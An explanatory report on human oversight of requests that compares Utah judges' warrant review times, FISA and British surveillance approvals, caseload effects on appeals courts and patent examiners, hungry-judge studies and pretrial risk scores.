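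However, this test removed every affidavit in each matching group, including the first, which the judge may have read more slowly and carefully than the later copies. A better test would have kept the first affidavit and removed only the later copies.

Resubmissions can be ruled out more confidently as an explanation for the short review times. A judge who has already read an application may need only a few seconds to check a correction, but most applications were approved on the first attempt, so excluding resubmissions changed the median review time for approvals by only three seconds.

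The remaining explanation is that judges skip text that doesn't matter. The median affidavit had 979 words, but 188 words of a typical form are boilerplate, standard wording unrelated to the case. The researchers used a language model to pick out the facts, which had a median length of 465 words. An average adult, who reads non-fiction at about 238 words a minute, would need about four minutes to read the whole affidavit but less than two to read the facts.

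De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. That conclusion is reasonable if it refers to the whole document, but it depends on how fast judges read. At 350 words a minute, a judge could read an affidavit of median length in 2 minutes 48 seconds, almost exactly the median approval time. A judge who went straight to the facts could usually read them at an ordinary pace and have about a minute left to think, which is a short time to decide whether to allow a search of someone's home, but very different from approving without reading.

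The fastest approvals are much harder to defend in this way. The researchers found 1,863 approvals that took a minute or less, excluding drink-driving warrants and resubmissions. These affidavits were about as long as usual, with a median of 438 words of facts, but the median review took 43 seconds. Reading that many words in that time would require about 610 words a minute, which is roughly how fast people can scan a page for particular words, and would leave the judge no time to weigh the facts or click the buttons.

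Some of those judges may already have known about the case. Shaughnessy said officers sometimes phone the judge before submitting an application, and the timestamps do not record such calls. Judges told the researchers they rarely talk to the officer before deciding, so calls probably explain few of the fast approvals.

### Does a longer affidavit get more time?

If judges read affidavits in full, longer ones should take longer to approve. The correlation between length and approval time was only 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers counted only the words that described facts, it was 0.066. Yet in their preferred regression, a statistical model that accounts for several factors at once, each extra word added about a tenth of a second, or about a minute for every 600 words.

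Part of the difference may come from the other factors in the model, which include the type of warrant, the district, the time of day and the judge's background. But the two results would be compatible even without them, because they measure different things. The regression estimates how much the average time rises with length. The correlation measures how closely individual reviews follow that average. For a simple comparison of two quantities,

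seconds per extra word = correlation × (spread of review times ÷ spread of lengths),

where spread means the standard deviation. Suppose affidavit lengths had a spread of 1,500 words and review times had a spread of 36 minutes, because judges left some applications open for hours. A correlation of 0.069 would then correspond to a tenth of a second per word. Length can affect the average noticeably and still explain only about 0.5% of the variation between reviews.

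Interruptions alone could produce the near-zero correlation, so it is weaker evidence of careless reading than it first appears. The regression result is more informative. Ordinary reading takes about a quarter of a second per word, and judges spent less than half that time per extra word. They may have skimmed all of the extra text, or read some long affidavits closely and barely looked at others.

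### Experience and differences between judges

Judges who had served longer spent less time on each warrant they approved, by about 13 seconds per additional year on the bench in the preferred model. At that rate, a judge with 15 years' experience would spend about two minutes less on average than one with five.

De Figueiredo and colleagues offer two explanations. Experienced judges may have become better at finding the passages that matter, which would maintain or improve the catch rate. Or repeated exposure to similar warrants may have led them to give each one too little attention, which would lower it. They do not report a catch rate, but they found no link between tenure and approval rates across all submissions. This slightly favours the first explanation, because judges who had stopped reading closely should have approved more.

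Senior judges may also be able to choose shifts with simpler warrants. The comparison is between different judges, not the same judges as they gain experience, so it cannot show that anyone sped up.

Professional background also mattered, in unexpected ways. Former criminal defence lawyers approved warrants more than two minutes faster on average than other judges. Former prosecutors were less likely to approve, with odds about 0.7 times those of other judges, which would lower an approval rate of 95% only to about 93%.

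Individual judges varied much more. Within one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. A few judges took a median of around a minute. Some approved nearly every application, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80%. The state's records did not name the judge who denied an application, so de Figueiredo and colleagues inferred it from shift patterns, as they explain in an appendix.

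Since most judges denied at least 4% or 5% of applications, the researchers suspect that those who denied none were treating review as a formality. The legal scholar Máximo Langer, reviewing the study for Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, found their concerns persuasive even though there is no agreed standard for how long a review should take. A record of no denials is stronger evidence against judges who decided more applications. If 5% of applications deserve denial, a competent judge with 31 decisions would have no reason to deny any of them about a fifth of the time. For a judge with 280 decisions, roughly the average, this would almost never happen by chance.

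However, judges on different shifts may not have received the same mix of applications. Several officers told the researchers that they held applications back until a more favourable judge came on call. If officers saved their weaker applications for lenient judges, the judges would differ in strictness more than their approval rates show.

### What the approved warrants contained

Quick approval matters mainly if it leads to mistakes. Michael Drechsel, a state court administrator, told The Salt Lake Tribune that the proper test was whether judges approved searches without probable cause, and that the courts had not seen this happen. Steven Burton of the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers replied that a judge who does not read an application carefully is right only by chance.

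De Figueiredo and colleagues read 231 randomly chosen approvals to look for mistakes. As they expected, most were justified, but they found several that had little or no basis for probable cause or were too broad. In one case, police found a stolen gun under a car's passenger seat and got a warrant for DNA swabs from two people. Police may have wanted to compare the swabs with DNA from the gun, but the affidavit did not explain why they needed the swabs. In another, an officer traced an illegal video to one person's internet connection and got permission to search everyone who lived at the address. The researchers thought the investigation was commendably thorough but arguably did not justify so broad a search.

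They then read 40 of the warrants that judges had approved within a minute. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search, although the affidavit contained nearly 2,700 words of dense facts. Another took 39 seconds to approve an application in which the officer or the system had put information in the wrong fields. The resulting warrant allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector" but did not name its owner or say where it was, so on paper it could have applied to anyone's phone of that description. The mistake was probably harmless, but a judge who read the finished warrant would have noticed it.

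These examples show that judges approved some warrants they should have questioned. The researchers did not publish a count, so the examples do not show how often this happened. If judges had wrongly approved five of the 231, the same rate across all approvals would mean about 650 bad warrants. Judges denied 2,195 applications, so even if every denial was correct, they would have caught at most 77% of the bad ones. If they had wrongly approved 23, the maximum would be a little over 40%. Judges would be better reviewers than Anthropic's testers in either case, and much better in the first, though the testers faced a different task.

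The researchers could not check the denials because the state had not kept the text of denied or withdrawn applications. They therefore could not estimate how many sound applications judges refused, or compare rejected applications with approved ones.

Judges seldom discover these mistakes either. An older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states found that defendants asked courts to exclude physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69% of all cases. Even when a warrant proves invalid, courts can often admit the evidence if the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Judges told the researchers that no routine process encouraged them to look at the results of searches they had approved.

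The judges also seem to underestimate how fast they review warrants. Those who talked to the researchers were shocked that any review took less than a minute.

### The judiciary's 12-minute average

In April 2026, the Utah judiciary disputed the study, saying that its own data showed an average of about 12 minutes per warrant (KSL NewsRadio, *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026). KSL described the study's three-minute median as an average, which made the disagreement look larger than it was.

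Half of the reviews take the median time or less. The mean is the total time divided by the number of reviews, so a few very long ones can raise it a lot. If nine reviews take three minutes each and the tenth takes an hour, the median is three minutes and the mean is almost nine.

Utah's records contain much more extreme cases, including one application that stayed open for 126 days. The clock keeps running when a judge opens an application and then turns to something else. The 126-day case alone adds more than five minutes to the mean for all 33,465 reviews. The mean was 22 minutes 45 seconds with every case included and 9 minutes 3 seconds after the researchers removed 17 reviews that lasted more than 60 hours.

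The judiciary's figure of 12 minutes falls between those two means, so it could come from similar data with a different rule for outliers, or from a different period. It is compatible with a median of about three minutes. The pattern was the same in an earlier year of state data, when the mean was about eight minutes but nearly 60% of approved warrants took less than three, according to Utah Public Radio's *Data*. In the study, more than three-quarters of reviews were shorter than even the adjusted mean of 9:03, so the median is a much better guide to the attention a typical application receives.

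The judiciary's other complaint could be more damaging. It said that it had identified inaccuracies in the underlying data almost a year before publication and that the researchers had chosen not to make its suggested corrections. KSL NewsRadio's report does not specify the errors. One possibility the researchers discuss is that the system sometimes logged judges out during a review. If the clock restarted when they logged back in, some recorded review times would be too short. The researchers found no evidence of this, but they acknowledge that their version of the data probably would not have shown it.

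Other features of the system make reviews look longer than they were, because the clock also counts interruptions and time the judge spends editing the warrant. Without an independent check on the timestamps, the three-minute median is strong but not conclusive evidence of how long judges had applications open. There is also no agreed standard for how long a review should take.

### Were the judges too busy?

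Officers submitted more applications each year, rising from an average of 26.75 a day in 2017 to 31.34 in 2018, 36.56 in 2019 and 42.20 in January 2020. De Figueiredo and colleagues suspect the number rose because officers had more digital evidence to request and the electronic system had made applying easier.

Even so, reviewing warrants did not take up a judge's whole day. With one on-call judge in each of eight districts, 42 applications a day is about five per judge, which would take about 15 minutes at the median speed. The district that includes Salt Lake City received about 15 applications a day. Those would take about 47 minutes at the median speed and about two and a quarter hours at the adjusted mean, though a backup judge may have shared the work.

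The number of warrants alone therefore cannot explain the short reviews, although the total workload might. On-call judges had many other urgent decisions to make, some at night, and Utah has about half as many trial judges per person as the national average.

The researchers did not compare busy shifts with quiet ones, or the start of a shift with its end, so their results are not evidence that volume or tiredness made judges less careful. The timestamps could be used to make these comparisons, but the analysis would need to account for differences between the applications that arrive at busy and quiet times. Researchers studying other courts have used sudden changes in caseload to get stronger evidence of cause and effect.

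Judges also reviewed warrants quickly before electronic queues existed. A 1985 study by Richard Van Duizend and colleagues, from a project that covered seven American cities in 1980, included observations of 84 warrant proceedings. The median proceeding lasted 2 minutes 12 seconds, even though the applicant appeared before the judge in person. The two studies measured time differently and covered different places, so they cannot show whether judges have slowed down since. But the older result makes it unlikely that Utah's judges review warrants quickly only because they do it on a screen.

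## Surveillance judges who review few applications with more help

Utah's on-call judges took a median of about three minutes to review a search warrant, usually alone and often between other duties. Judges who approve surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists also hear only the government's side, but they have more help. In the United States, the judges and their staff see a draft application a week in advance. In Britain, a minister normally decides that a warrant is justified before a judge sees it.

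### How the American court handles a draft

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) created a special court to authorise surveillance for intelligence purposes. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 members from federal trial judges, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026). Before approving a wiretap or a physical search, a judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. For a wiretap, the judge must also find probable cause that a foreign power or its agent is using, or is about to use, the phone or account. The target has no chance to appear and does not learn of the order, according to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, an overview by the privacy group EPIC.

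The government normally has to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court's lawyers and judges read this draft and raise questions. The government can then add facts, narrow its request or drop it. If it goes ahead, it files a signed, final application only after this review.

*US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies* (Swift, 2026) reports typical questions from James Boasberg, a former presiding judge of the FISA court. A judge might ask how the government knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a particular computer, or whether a suspicious contact could have been innocent. A Utah judge could notice the same gaps but would have to contact the officer or deny the application to get an answer.

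### Why the same court can look strict or lenient

In 2025 the court received 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. According to the Department of Justice (2026), which cites the federal courts' statistics, the judges granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. They changed or refused about 39%.

The department's own count covers only final applications. The judges modified the orders in eight of those 254 applications, or about 3%. Anyone who saw only this count could reasonably conclude that the court was a rubber stamp.

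Both counts can be right because most of the changes happen while the application is still a draft. Suppose the government proposes 90 days of surveillance and the judge will allow only 60. The government rewrites the order and files a final application for 60 days, which the judge approves unchanged. The courts count this as a modified order, but the department counts it as an approval without modification. The same thing happened in 2025 with all three requests for business records, which the courts counted as modified and the department did not.

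The courts also count a draft as denied if the government abandons it after learning that the judge would refuse it. The totals differ by three, so all three full denials were probably abandoned drafts.

The 39% figure is better evidence of active review, but it doesn't measure the share of flawed applications that judges catch. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts says in its report for 2024 that a modification can be a new reporting requirement or a shorter period of surveillance, so many of the modified requests may have been justified. The courts also don't count cases where the government answers a judge's doubts by adding facts to the application, and these are some of the most useful interventions. And the government may send rougher drafts because it expects comments.

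The share of changed or refused applications also varies from year to year.

| Outcome of proposed applications | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |
| Changed or refused | 26% | 39% |

Boasberg said that the court requires changes to about 20% of applications. That matches the share modified in 2024 but is well below the 32% modified in 2025. Two years of figures are not enough to explain the increase. The judges may have become stricter as the number of applications fell, but Congress had also changed the rules in April 2024, and a single legal objection could have affected many similar requests.

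### The British double lock

Under Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, a minister decides whether to issue a warrant to intercept someone's communications, and a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, then has to approve that decision. People call this the double lock because neither the minister nor the judge can normally authorise the surveillance alone.

Officials often question a request before it reaches a judge. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) said in its report for 2018 that the minister's department discusses many requests with the agency, including most of the novel or contentious ones, to make sure they are necessary and proportionate.

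The commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions on whether the warrant is necessary on grounds that the Act allows, and whether the surveillance is proportionate to what it is meant to achieve. The Act requires commissioners to assess those conclusions by the standards a court would use in a judicial review. They must also review them carefully enough to comply with the Act's privacy duties.

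In judicial review, British courts check whether a public body has acted lawfully. In its weakest form, a judge intervenes only if no reasonable official could have made the decision. The commissioners said in 2018 that they would do more than this. Computer Weekly reported that an advisory notice from Sir Adrian Fulford, then the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, went further than many commentators had expected in letting commissioners challenge a warrant's necessity and proportionality. But IPCO (2018) said the notice does not bind the commissioners.

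Even so, a British commissioner reviews a decision that a minister has already made, while an American judge makes a fresh finding of probable cause. This could make the British review weaker. In the flight experiment with two-person crews, a second person did not reduce errors, perhaps because each assumed that the other was watching. A commissioner may assume that the minister's officials have checked the facts, and the minister may expect the commissioner to find any mistake. No comparable experiment has tested commissioners, and their separate role and legal duties may make them less likely to assume that others have checked.

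The latest British figures, for 2024, come from IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). The table covers requests that a commissioner could refuse.

| Type of request | Considered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Interception of a target's communications | 3,059 | 1 |
| Hacking of a target's devices ("equipment interference") | 3,036 | 8 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 3 |
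| Classes of bulk personal datasets | 90 | 1 |
| All others | 886 | 0 |
| Total | 7,215 | 13 |

The commissioners therefore refused about 0.2% of requests. They asked the applicant or others outside IPCO for clarification in 93 cases, and most of those applicants then supplied enough information or revised the request. If none of these cases overlapped with the refusals, commissioners questioned or refused about 1.5% of requests, which is the maximum.

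The British count starts after officials have questioned the agency and a minister has agreed, so it leaves out bad requests that the minister's department stopped. This makes it more like the American count of final applications than the count of drafts. These figures therefore do not show that British judges are less careful than American ones.

In urgent cases, the minister can issue a warrant immediately and the Act requires a commissioner to review it afterwards. In 2024, 9% of interception warrants and 19% of hacking warrants were urgent. A commissioner who refuses an urgent warrant may have to stop surveillance that has already begun.

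IPCO reduced the number of commissioners from 15 to 13 in October 2024 and cut each one's annual commitment from 90 days to 80. That lowered the total from 1,350 working days a year to 1,040, a 23% cut. IPCO said that this would not reduce the service for authorisations. The total may have changed since, because IPCO (2025) announced that two new commissioners would join in May 2025.

With 1,040 days available, the 2024 workload would come to about seven decisions per commissioner per day, or an average of a little over an hour per decision in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The time available must be lower than this because commissioners also help with inspections and other work. IPCO's figures don't measure how long commissioners spend reading.

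Judicial commissioners do not review most requests for communications data, such as records of who phoned whom. British authorities obtained 345,567 authorisations for this data in 2024, and IPCO's trained staff decide many of the requests. The commissioners can therefore concentrate on more intrusive powers.

### What the judge never sees

A careful judge can question a weak claim in an application, but may have no reason to suspect that the applicant has left something out. The best-known example is the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The court approved four applications to monitor him.

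According to National Review, the Justice Department inspector general's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, which relied on an unverified dossier by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. The FBI had also failed to tell the department's lawyers about significant information, much of which contradicted or weakened its case. The inspector general found no evidence that the FBI had opened the wider investigation for political reasons.

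The errors and omissions made the evidence for probable cause look stronger than it was. In a passage quoted by The Daily Wire, the inspector general traced them to agents who gave the department's lawyers "wrong or incomplete information" and did not flag important issues. The lawyers who prepared the applications and the judges who approved them therefore worked from the same incomplete account. Another reviewer would probably not have helped without access to the FBI's own files.

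If an application says a man met a foreign intelligence officer three times, a judge can ask when they met and how the FBI knows. But the judge is unlikely to ask whether the man had reported the meetings to the American government unless something in the application suggests he did.

The inspector general then checked whether other applications had similar problems. The FBI's Woods Procedures require agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual claim in an application. For example, if an application says that the target travelled on a certain date, the file might contain a plane ticket. The FBI introduced these rules in 2001 after errors in numerous earlier applications, according to DOJ OIG.

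For this check, the inspector general chose 29 applications from more than 700, covering eight FBI field offices, according to the Reiss Center's *OIG FISA Report Analysis* (2020). The FBI could not find the files for four of them. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI’s FISA Applications* reports that the FBI did not know whether three of those files had ever existed. The other 25 applications averaged about 20 apparent errors or poorly supported claims each.

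Most of these problems were probably harmless, since a claim can be true even if the agent did not keep the document that supports it. The Justice Department said in 2020 that most of the errors were minor and that none invalidated the court's authorisation, according to Gordon (2020). In a later audit, DOJ OIG reported that the department had told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. The department was judging its own applications, so its assessment deserves some caution, but the figures are not evidence that most of the 29 were as flawed as Page's.

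Comparing an application with its supporting file mainly reveals claims that are wrong or unsupported, and is a poor way to find important facts that an agent left out of both. The check of 29 applications therefore provides little evidence about how often the FBI omits information that would help the target, a large part of the problem in Page's case.

British commissioners have one advantage because their organisation, IPCO, also inspects the agencies. It carried out 393 inspections in 2024, and inspectors can look for problems that an application would not reveal. But they depend on the agencies and ministers for access. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to give the Investigatory Powers Commissioner certain documents, the first such refusal by a public authority, and the government did not release them until September 2024.

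British judges have also received false evidence from an intelligence agency. IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2026) concerns evidence that MI5, the domestic security service, gave to the High Court and a specialist tribunal in a dispute about an agent known as X. The case shows that senior judges can be misled even when the government faces an opponent, although it did not involve warrant applications.

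### New duties and outside lawyers

The inspector general's audit made ten recommendations to the FBI and the Justice Department. Both accepted all ten and had carried out five by the time the audit came out, according to DOJ OIG.

In April 2024, Congress went further by requiring every application to the court to include a certification that it is accurate and complete, along with any potentially exculpatory information the applicant knows about that adds something new. Applications for wiretaps and searches must identify and corroborate information from political sources or the press. The court must also appoint lawyers to review wiretap applications according to set guidelines.

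When the government wants to extend surveillance of an American, the judge who approved it must generally review the request. The government must also summarise what the earlier surveillance found. A judge who remembers the original suspicion can then ask whether months of surveillance have supported it, which is harder for someone new to the case.

The duty to disclose helpful facts addresses the main failure in Page's case most directly, but it still relies on the applicant. FBI policy already required applications to be "scrupulously accurate" when agents prepared those on Page. The new law adds penalties for deliberate misconduct, which may deter lying but will do less about an agent who does not realise that a fact matters or never passes it on to the lawyers. The government does not publish an estimate of how many omissions the new rules have prevented.

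The court can also appoint an outside lawyer or technical expert, known as an amicus curiae ("friend of the court"). An amicus can present arguments for privacy and civil liberties that the judge would otherwise not hear. Since 2015 the court has had to appoint one when an application raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds the appointment inappropriate.

In January 2025, the court denied an FBI application to use a classified surveillance technique, after appointing an amicus in the case. It found no probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using, or about to use, each of the places or facilities the FBI wanted to monitor (ODNI, 2025). The amicus may have influenced the result, but the judge might have reached it anyway.

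The surveillance court and its appeal court rarely appoint an outside lawyer, known as an amicus. They made seven such appointments in 2024, when the surveillance court received 352 applications, so at least 98% of applications had no outside lawyer. Some of the seven may not have concerned individual targets, because the 2024 law also generally requires an amicus when the court reviews the government's programme for monitoring foreigners abroad. ODNI describes appointments of this kind in 2025.

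An amicus would also be unlikely to help with another case like Page's. The court appoints one when an application raises an unusual legal question, but an application with a crucial fact missing can look routine. Finding that fact would take access to the FBI's investigative files and time to search them. Random checks of those files by people outside the investigation would suit this task better than more legal argument.

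### Compared with judges on call

The American surveillance court received about five wiretap and search applications a week in 2025, or 23 a year for each of its 11 judges. In Utah, a single on-call judge received about five warrant applications a day by January 2020. British commissioners handle at least as many requests per working day as Utah's on-call judges, but they can spend much longer on each because they set aside whole days for the work. This makes it less convincing that the American surveillance judges review more carefully because they have fewer applications.

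Warrants took up only a small part of a Utah judge's day. Halving the number of applications would have saved each judge a few minutes. With other urgent cases waiting, judges would still have had no advance notice, no lawyer to check the facts, and no chance to question a draft before deciding.

The surveillance systems also differ from Utah's in other ways. Specialist lawyers prepare the American surveillance applications, while Utah's police officers fill in a template. The surveillance is secret and can last for months, so judges may see a mistake as more serious. There are no published catch rates for any of the three systems, so it is not certain that the slower reviews stop a larger share of bad requests.

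A state court could test the value of preparation by assigning a staff lawyer to a random half of its on-call shifts, without changing the number of applications, and having independent reviewers examine a sample of the decisions from both halves. A second trial could reduce the number of applications per shift and leave everything else the same.

Some warrants, such as those to test a suspected drunk driver's blood, are too urgent for police to send the judge a draft a week ahead. A court could still reserve longer review for searches that can wait, but doing this for very large numbers of requests would take many more lawyers and judges.

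## Judges under heavier caseloads and judges given risk scores

In 2002 the US government sped up its handling of deportation cases, and the caseloads of two federal appeals courts rose by more than 40%. Caseloads at the other regional appeals courts changed much less. This accidental difference provides better evidence than the records from Utah or the surveillance courts about how extra volume affects judges who review other people's decisions.

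### A flood of immigration cases

Attorney General John Ashcroft had promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 deportation cases. The Justice Department's immigration appeals board then let one member, instead of the usual three, uphold a deportation without explaining why. Many more people appealed to the federal appeals courts. Most of these appeals went to the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, or the Second, which covers New York and neighbouring states.

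Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, looked for the effect in a separate group of cases, civil appeals from the federal trial courts, including contract, copyright and job discrimination disputes. Immigration appeals bypass the trial courts, so they could affect the civil appeals only by competing for the time of the same judges and staff. This design avoids the problem that when a court's caseload grows, the new cases may be weaker than the old ones, and the court will then reverse a smaller share of decisions even if it reads each one just as carefully.

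Appeals judges do a job much like that of people who review machine recommendations, because they decide whether to let a trial judge's answer stand. From 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit reversed at least part of the decision in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth Circuit in about 13%. Three years into a surge in their caseloads, both courts' rates had fallen by about four percentage points, while rates elsewhere had stayed fairly flat. In these two courts, about 40 of every 1,000 civil appeals now failed that would probably have succeeded before the surge.

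The fall remained when Huang left out people without lawyers, and when he also left out cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with immigration appeals too. The Second Circuit's reversals had also dropped during an earlier shortage of judges, when five of its 13 seats were vacant by the spring of 1998, and they recovered once the Senate had filled four of those seats. Politics is an unlikely cause, because the departures and the appointments both raised the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents. This episode strengthens the case considerably, because only two of the 11 courts in the main comparison received the surge, and those two could have changed for other reasons.

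If every earlier reversal was right and trial judges kept making mistakes at the same rate, the drop in reversals means that the share of mistakes the Second Circuit corrected fell by more than a third. But some of the earlier reversals may have been wrong. Huang also points out that an overworked appeals court could introduce errors by intervening as often as before, so deferring to a trial judge who has spent longer on the case may be sensible.

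The court records do not show what changed inside the courts. Judges may have relied more on their staff or heard less argument. Huang cites Judge Ruggero Aldisert's warning that judges short of time may be tempted to affirm because a reversal requires a researched opinion. In Utah's warrant system, refusing a warrant also takes longer than approving one.

Few people seem to have noticed the change. The official standards of review stayed the same, and the number of civil appeals did not drop sharply. Judge Richard Posner had once suspected that heavy caseloads made appeals courts more deferential, but in 2006 he wrote that the courts had coped "relatively painlessly".

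### Patent examiners with less time per application

The US Patent Office gives its examiners fewer hours per application each time they reach a higher pay grade. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), used this rule to study how review time affects approvals. They compared the grant rates of about 9,000 examiners before and after promotions, across more than a million applications. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so promoted examiners should not receive better applications than before.

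The law presumes that an invention deserves a patent. An examiner who rejects an application must explain why, often after a long search through earlier patents and publications, while granting it requires almost no explanation. The table shows the hours examiners are allowed per application in a simple field and a complex one, and how grant rates changed as examiners were promoted.

| Pay grade | Hours per application, compound tools | Hours per application, artificial intelligence | Grant rate compared with GS-7 |
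|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | +3.8 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | +7.7 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | +11.5 points |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | +14.8 points |
| GS-13, can sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | +16.8 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | +18.6 points |

The last column may overstate the effect of time, because examiners also gain experience as they are promoted. When Frakes and Wasserman accounted for experience separately, the total increase in the grant rate was 10.3 points, which is still large given an average rate of 68%.

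Examiners' grant rates jumped at each promotion, then tended to fall while they stayed at the same grade. By the ninth year at GS-14, the rates were more than five percentage points lower than at the start of that grade. If years of similar files had made examiners careless, the rates should have kept rising between promotions. Instead, examiners seem to have become better at finding grounds for rejection until the next promotion cut their hours.

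Grant rates rose even at the early promotions, before the formal checks on examiners' work changed, so the lighter supervision of senior examiners probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Rejections for obviousness declined most clearly. A shortage of time explains this better than general laziness, because these rejections take the longest to prepare. An examiner may have to piece together several earlier inventions to support one.

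Frakes and Wasserman judged the quality of the extra patents by looking at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which spend more on each application. Patents that examiners granted at GS-14 were seven percentage points less likely to succeed at both foreign offices than those they granted at GS-7. This drop implies that the extra patents were much weaker than the rest. If an examiner's grant rate rose from 54% to 72% and the share of granted patents that succeed abroad fell from 49% to 42%, roughly in line with the study's estimates, only about 21% of the extra patents would succeed abroad.

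Foreign patent offices can make mistakes too, but later challenges in the United States support the same conclusion, according to Jotwell. Applicants were also no more likely to appeal when a hurried examiner rejected them, according to the same article, so time pressure seems to have led mainly to wrongful approvals. An estimate described in the article found that more thorough examination would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in legal and application costs.

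The appeals courts and the patent office both moved towards the decision that takes less work, which is usually approval for people who review requests. Patent examiners had between 10 and 45 hours for each application, so a shortage of time can weaken review even when reviewers have hours to decide.

### Parole rulings before and after a break

The most famous evidence on tired judges comes from Israel. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso studied 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days. The judges presided over two parole boards, and on each board a criminologist and a social worker advised the judge, according to a passage from the study quoted in Good Authority. Two food breaks divided each day into three sessions. Favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost none at the end,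 then returned to about 65% after the break.

The researchers suggested that decision fatigue might make judges more likely to leave things as they were, which meant keeping the prisoner in prison. Even if this is right, it does not predict that tired judges become stricter with the police, because approving a warrant is usually the easier choice.

The pattern could also come from the order of the cases. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected in 2011 that the boards usually tried to finish one prison's cases before a break and often left prisoners without lawyers until last. Those prisoners were less likely to get parole whatever the time of day. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the effect remained after they controlled for legal representation, but the order of the cases was still not random.

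*The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) used simulations to show that a judge who never gets tired could produce much of the pattern of fewer favourable rulings before a break and more after it. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes on average, and refusals about five. Suppose a judge has six minutes left before lunch. The judge deals with the next case if it looks like a quick refusal, but leaves a possible release until after lunch. The last cases before lunch will then mostly be refusals, and a likely release may open the next session.

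A session has time for many cases only if most of them are short. Refusals tend to be short, so the cases heard very late in a session come disproportionately from sessions full of refusals. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* notes that the late points on the study's graph are based on fewer cases than the early ones. Mind Hacks (2016) concludes that Glöckner's simulation makes the original interpretation much less certain but does not settle the matter.

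The psychologist Daniël Lakens argues in Nautilus that readers should dismiss the finding because the effect is too large for any psychological cause. This is a good argument against attributing the whole drop to hunger or tiredness, but it does not rule out their having a small effect alongside the scheduling problems.

Later court data suggest that any such effect is small. Ravi Shroff and Konstantinos Vamvourellis, in *Pretrial Release Judgments and Decision Fatigue* (2022), studied bail hearings in a large American city. Release rates fell modestly in the hours before lunch and dinner but did not recover after the meal, as they should have if judges had needed food and rest. The share of prosecutors' bail requests that judges accepted did not seem to vary with the time of day or after a meal break. This result is more relevant to judges who approve requests from the state.

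Hunger does not consistently make judges harsher. Sultan Mehmood, Avner Seror and Daniel Chen (2023) found that Muslim judges in India and Pakistan acquitted more defendants when the Ramadan fast was longer. Fasting is also a religious practice that encourages mercy, so hunger may have little to do with this result.

Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, warns against using the Israeli study of hungry judges to argue for AI in law. That study is also weak support for limiting judges' shifts. The bail data and the Swedish nurses' steady decisions late in their shifts make a dramatic decline over an ordinary working day unlikely, but they do not rule out a decline over several hundred rapid approvals.

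### What a pretrial risk score tells a judge

After an arrest, an American judge often has to decide whether to release the person before trial and on what conditions. Many courts give judges a risk score for this decision. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known systems, uses a person's age and roughly eight facts about their criminal history to estimate the risks of missing a court date, committing a new crime, and committing a new violent crime. Some counties also use rules that turn these scores into a recommendation.

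These scores are only moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a review of six pretrial tools whose AUC, a measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Given one person who will get into trouble and one who will not, a score with an AUC of 0.7 ranks the first as riskier about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Judges therefore have good reason to depart from such scores fairly often, and they may also have information that the software lacks, such as how the person behaved in court.

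### Kentucky's judges return to old habits

In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider risk scores. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail, but the share of people released before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded as judges returned to their earlier habits. By the start of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020). The extra releases also led to more missed court dates and more crime before trial.

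Automation complacency would instead predict that judges follow the scores more as they get used to them. But a judge at a bail hearing can easily ignore a score. The Intercept reported that nobody supervised how Kentucky's judges used the scores and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that sentencing recommendations in Virginia also lost influence over time.

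### The Dane County trial

Judges may agree with a score because it influenced them or because they would have made the same decision anyway. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, could distinguish these explanations because the court produced a PSA recommendation for every case but showed it to the judge in only a randomly chosen half. The recommendation was either cash bail, which requires a deposit, or a signature bond, which allows release without a deposit.

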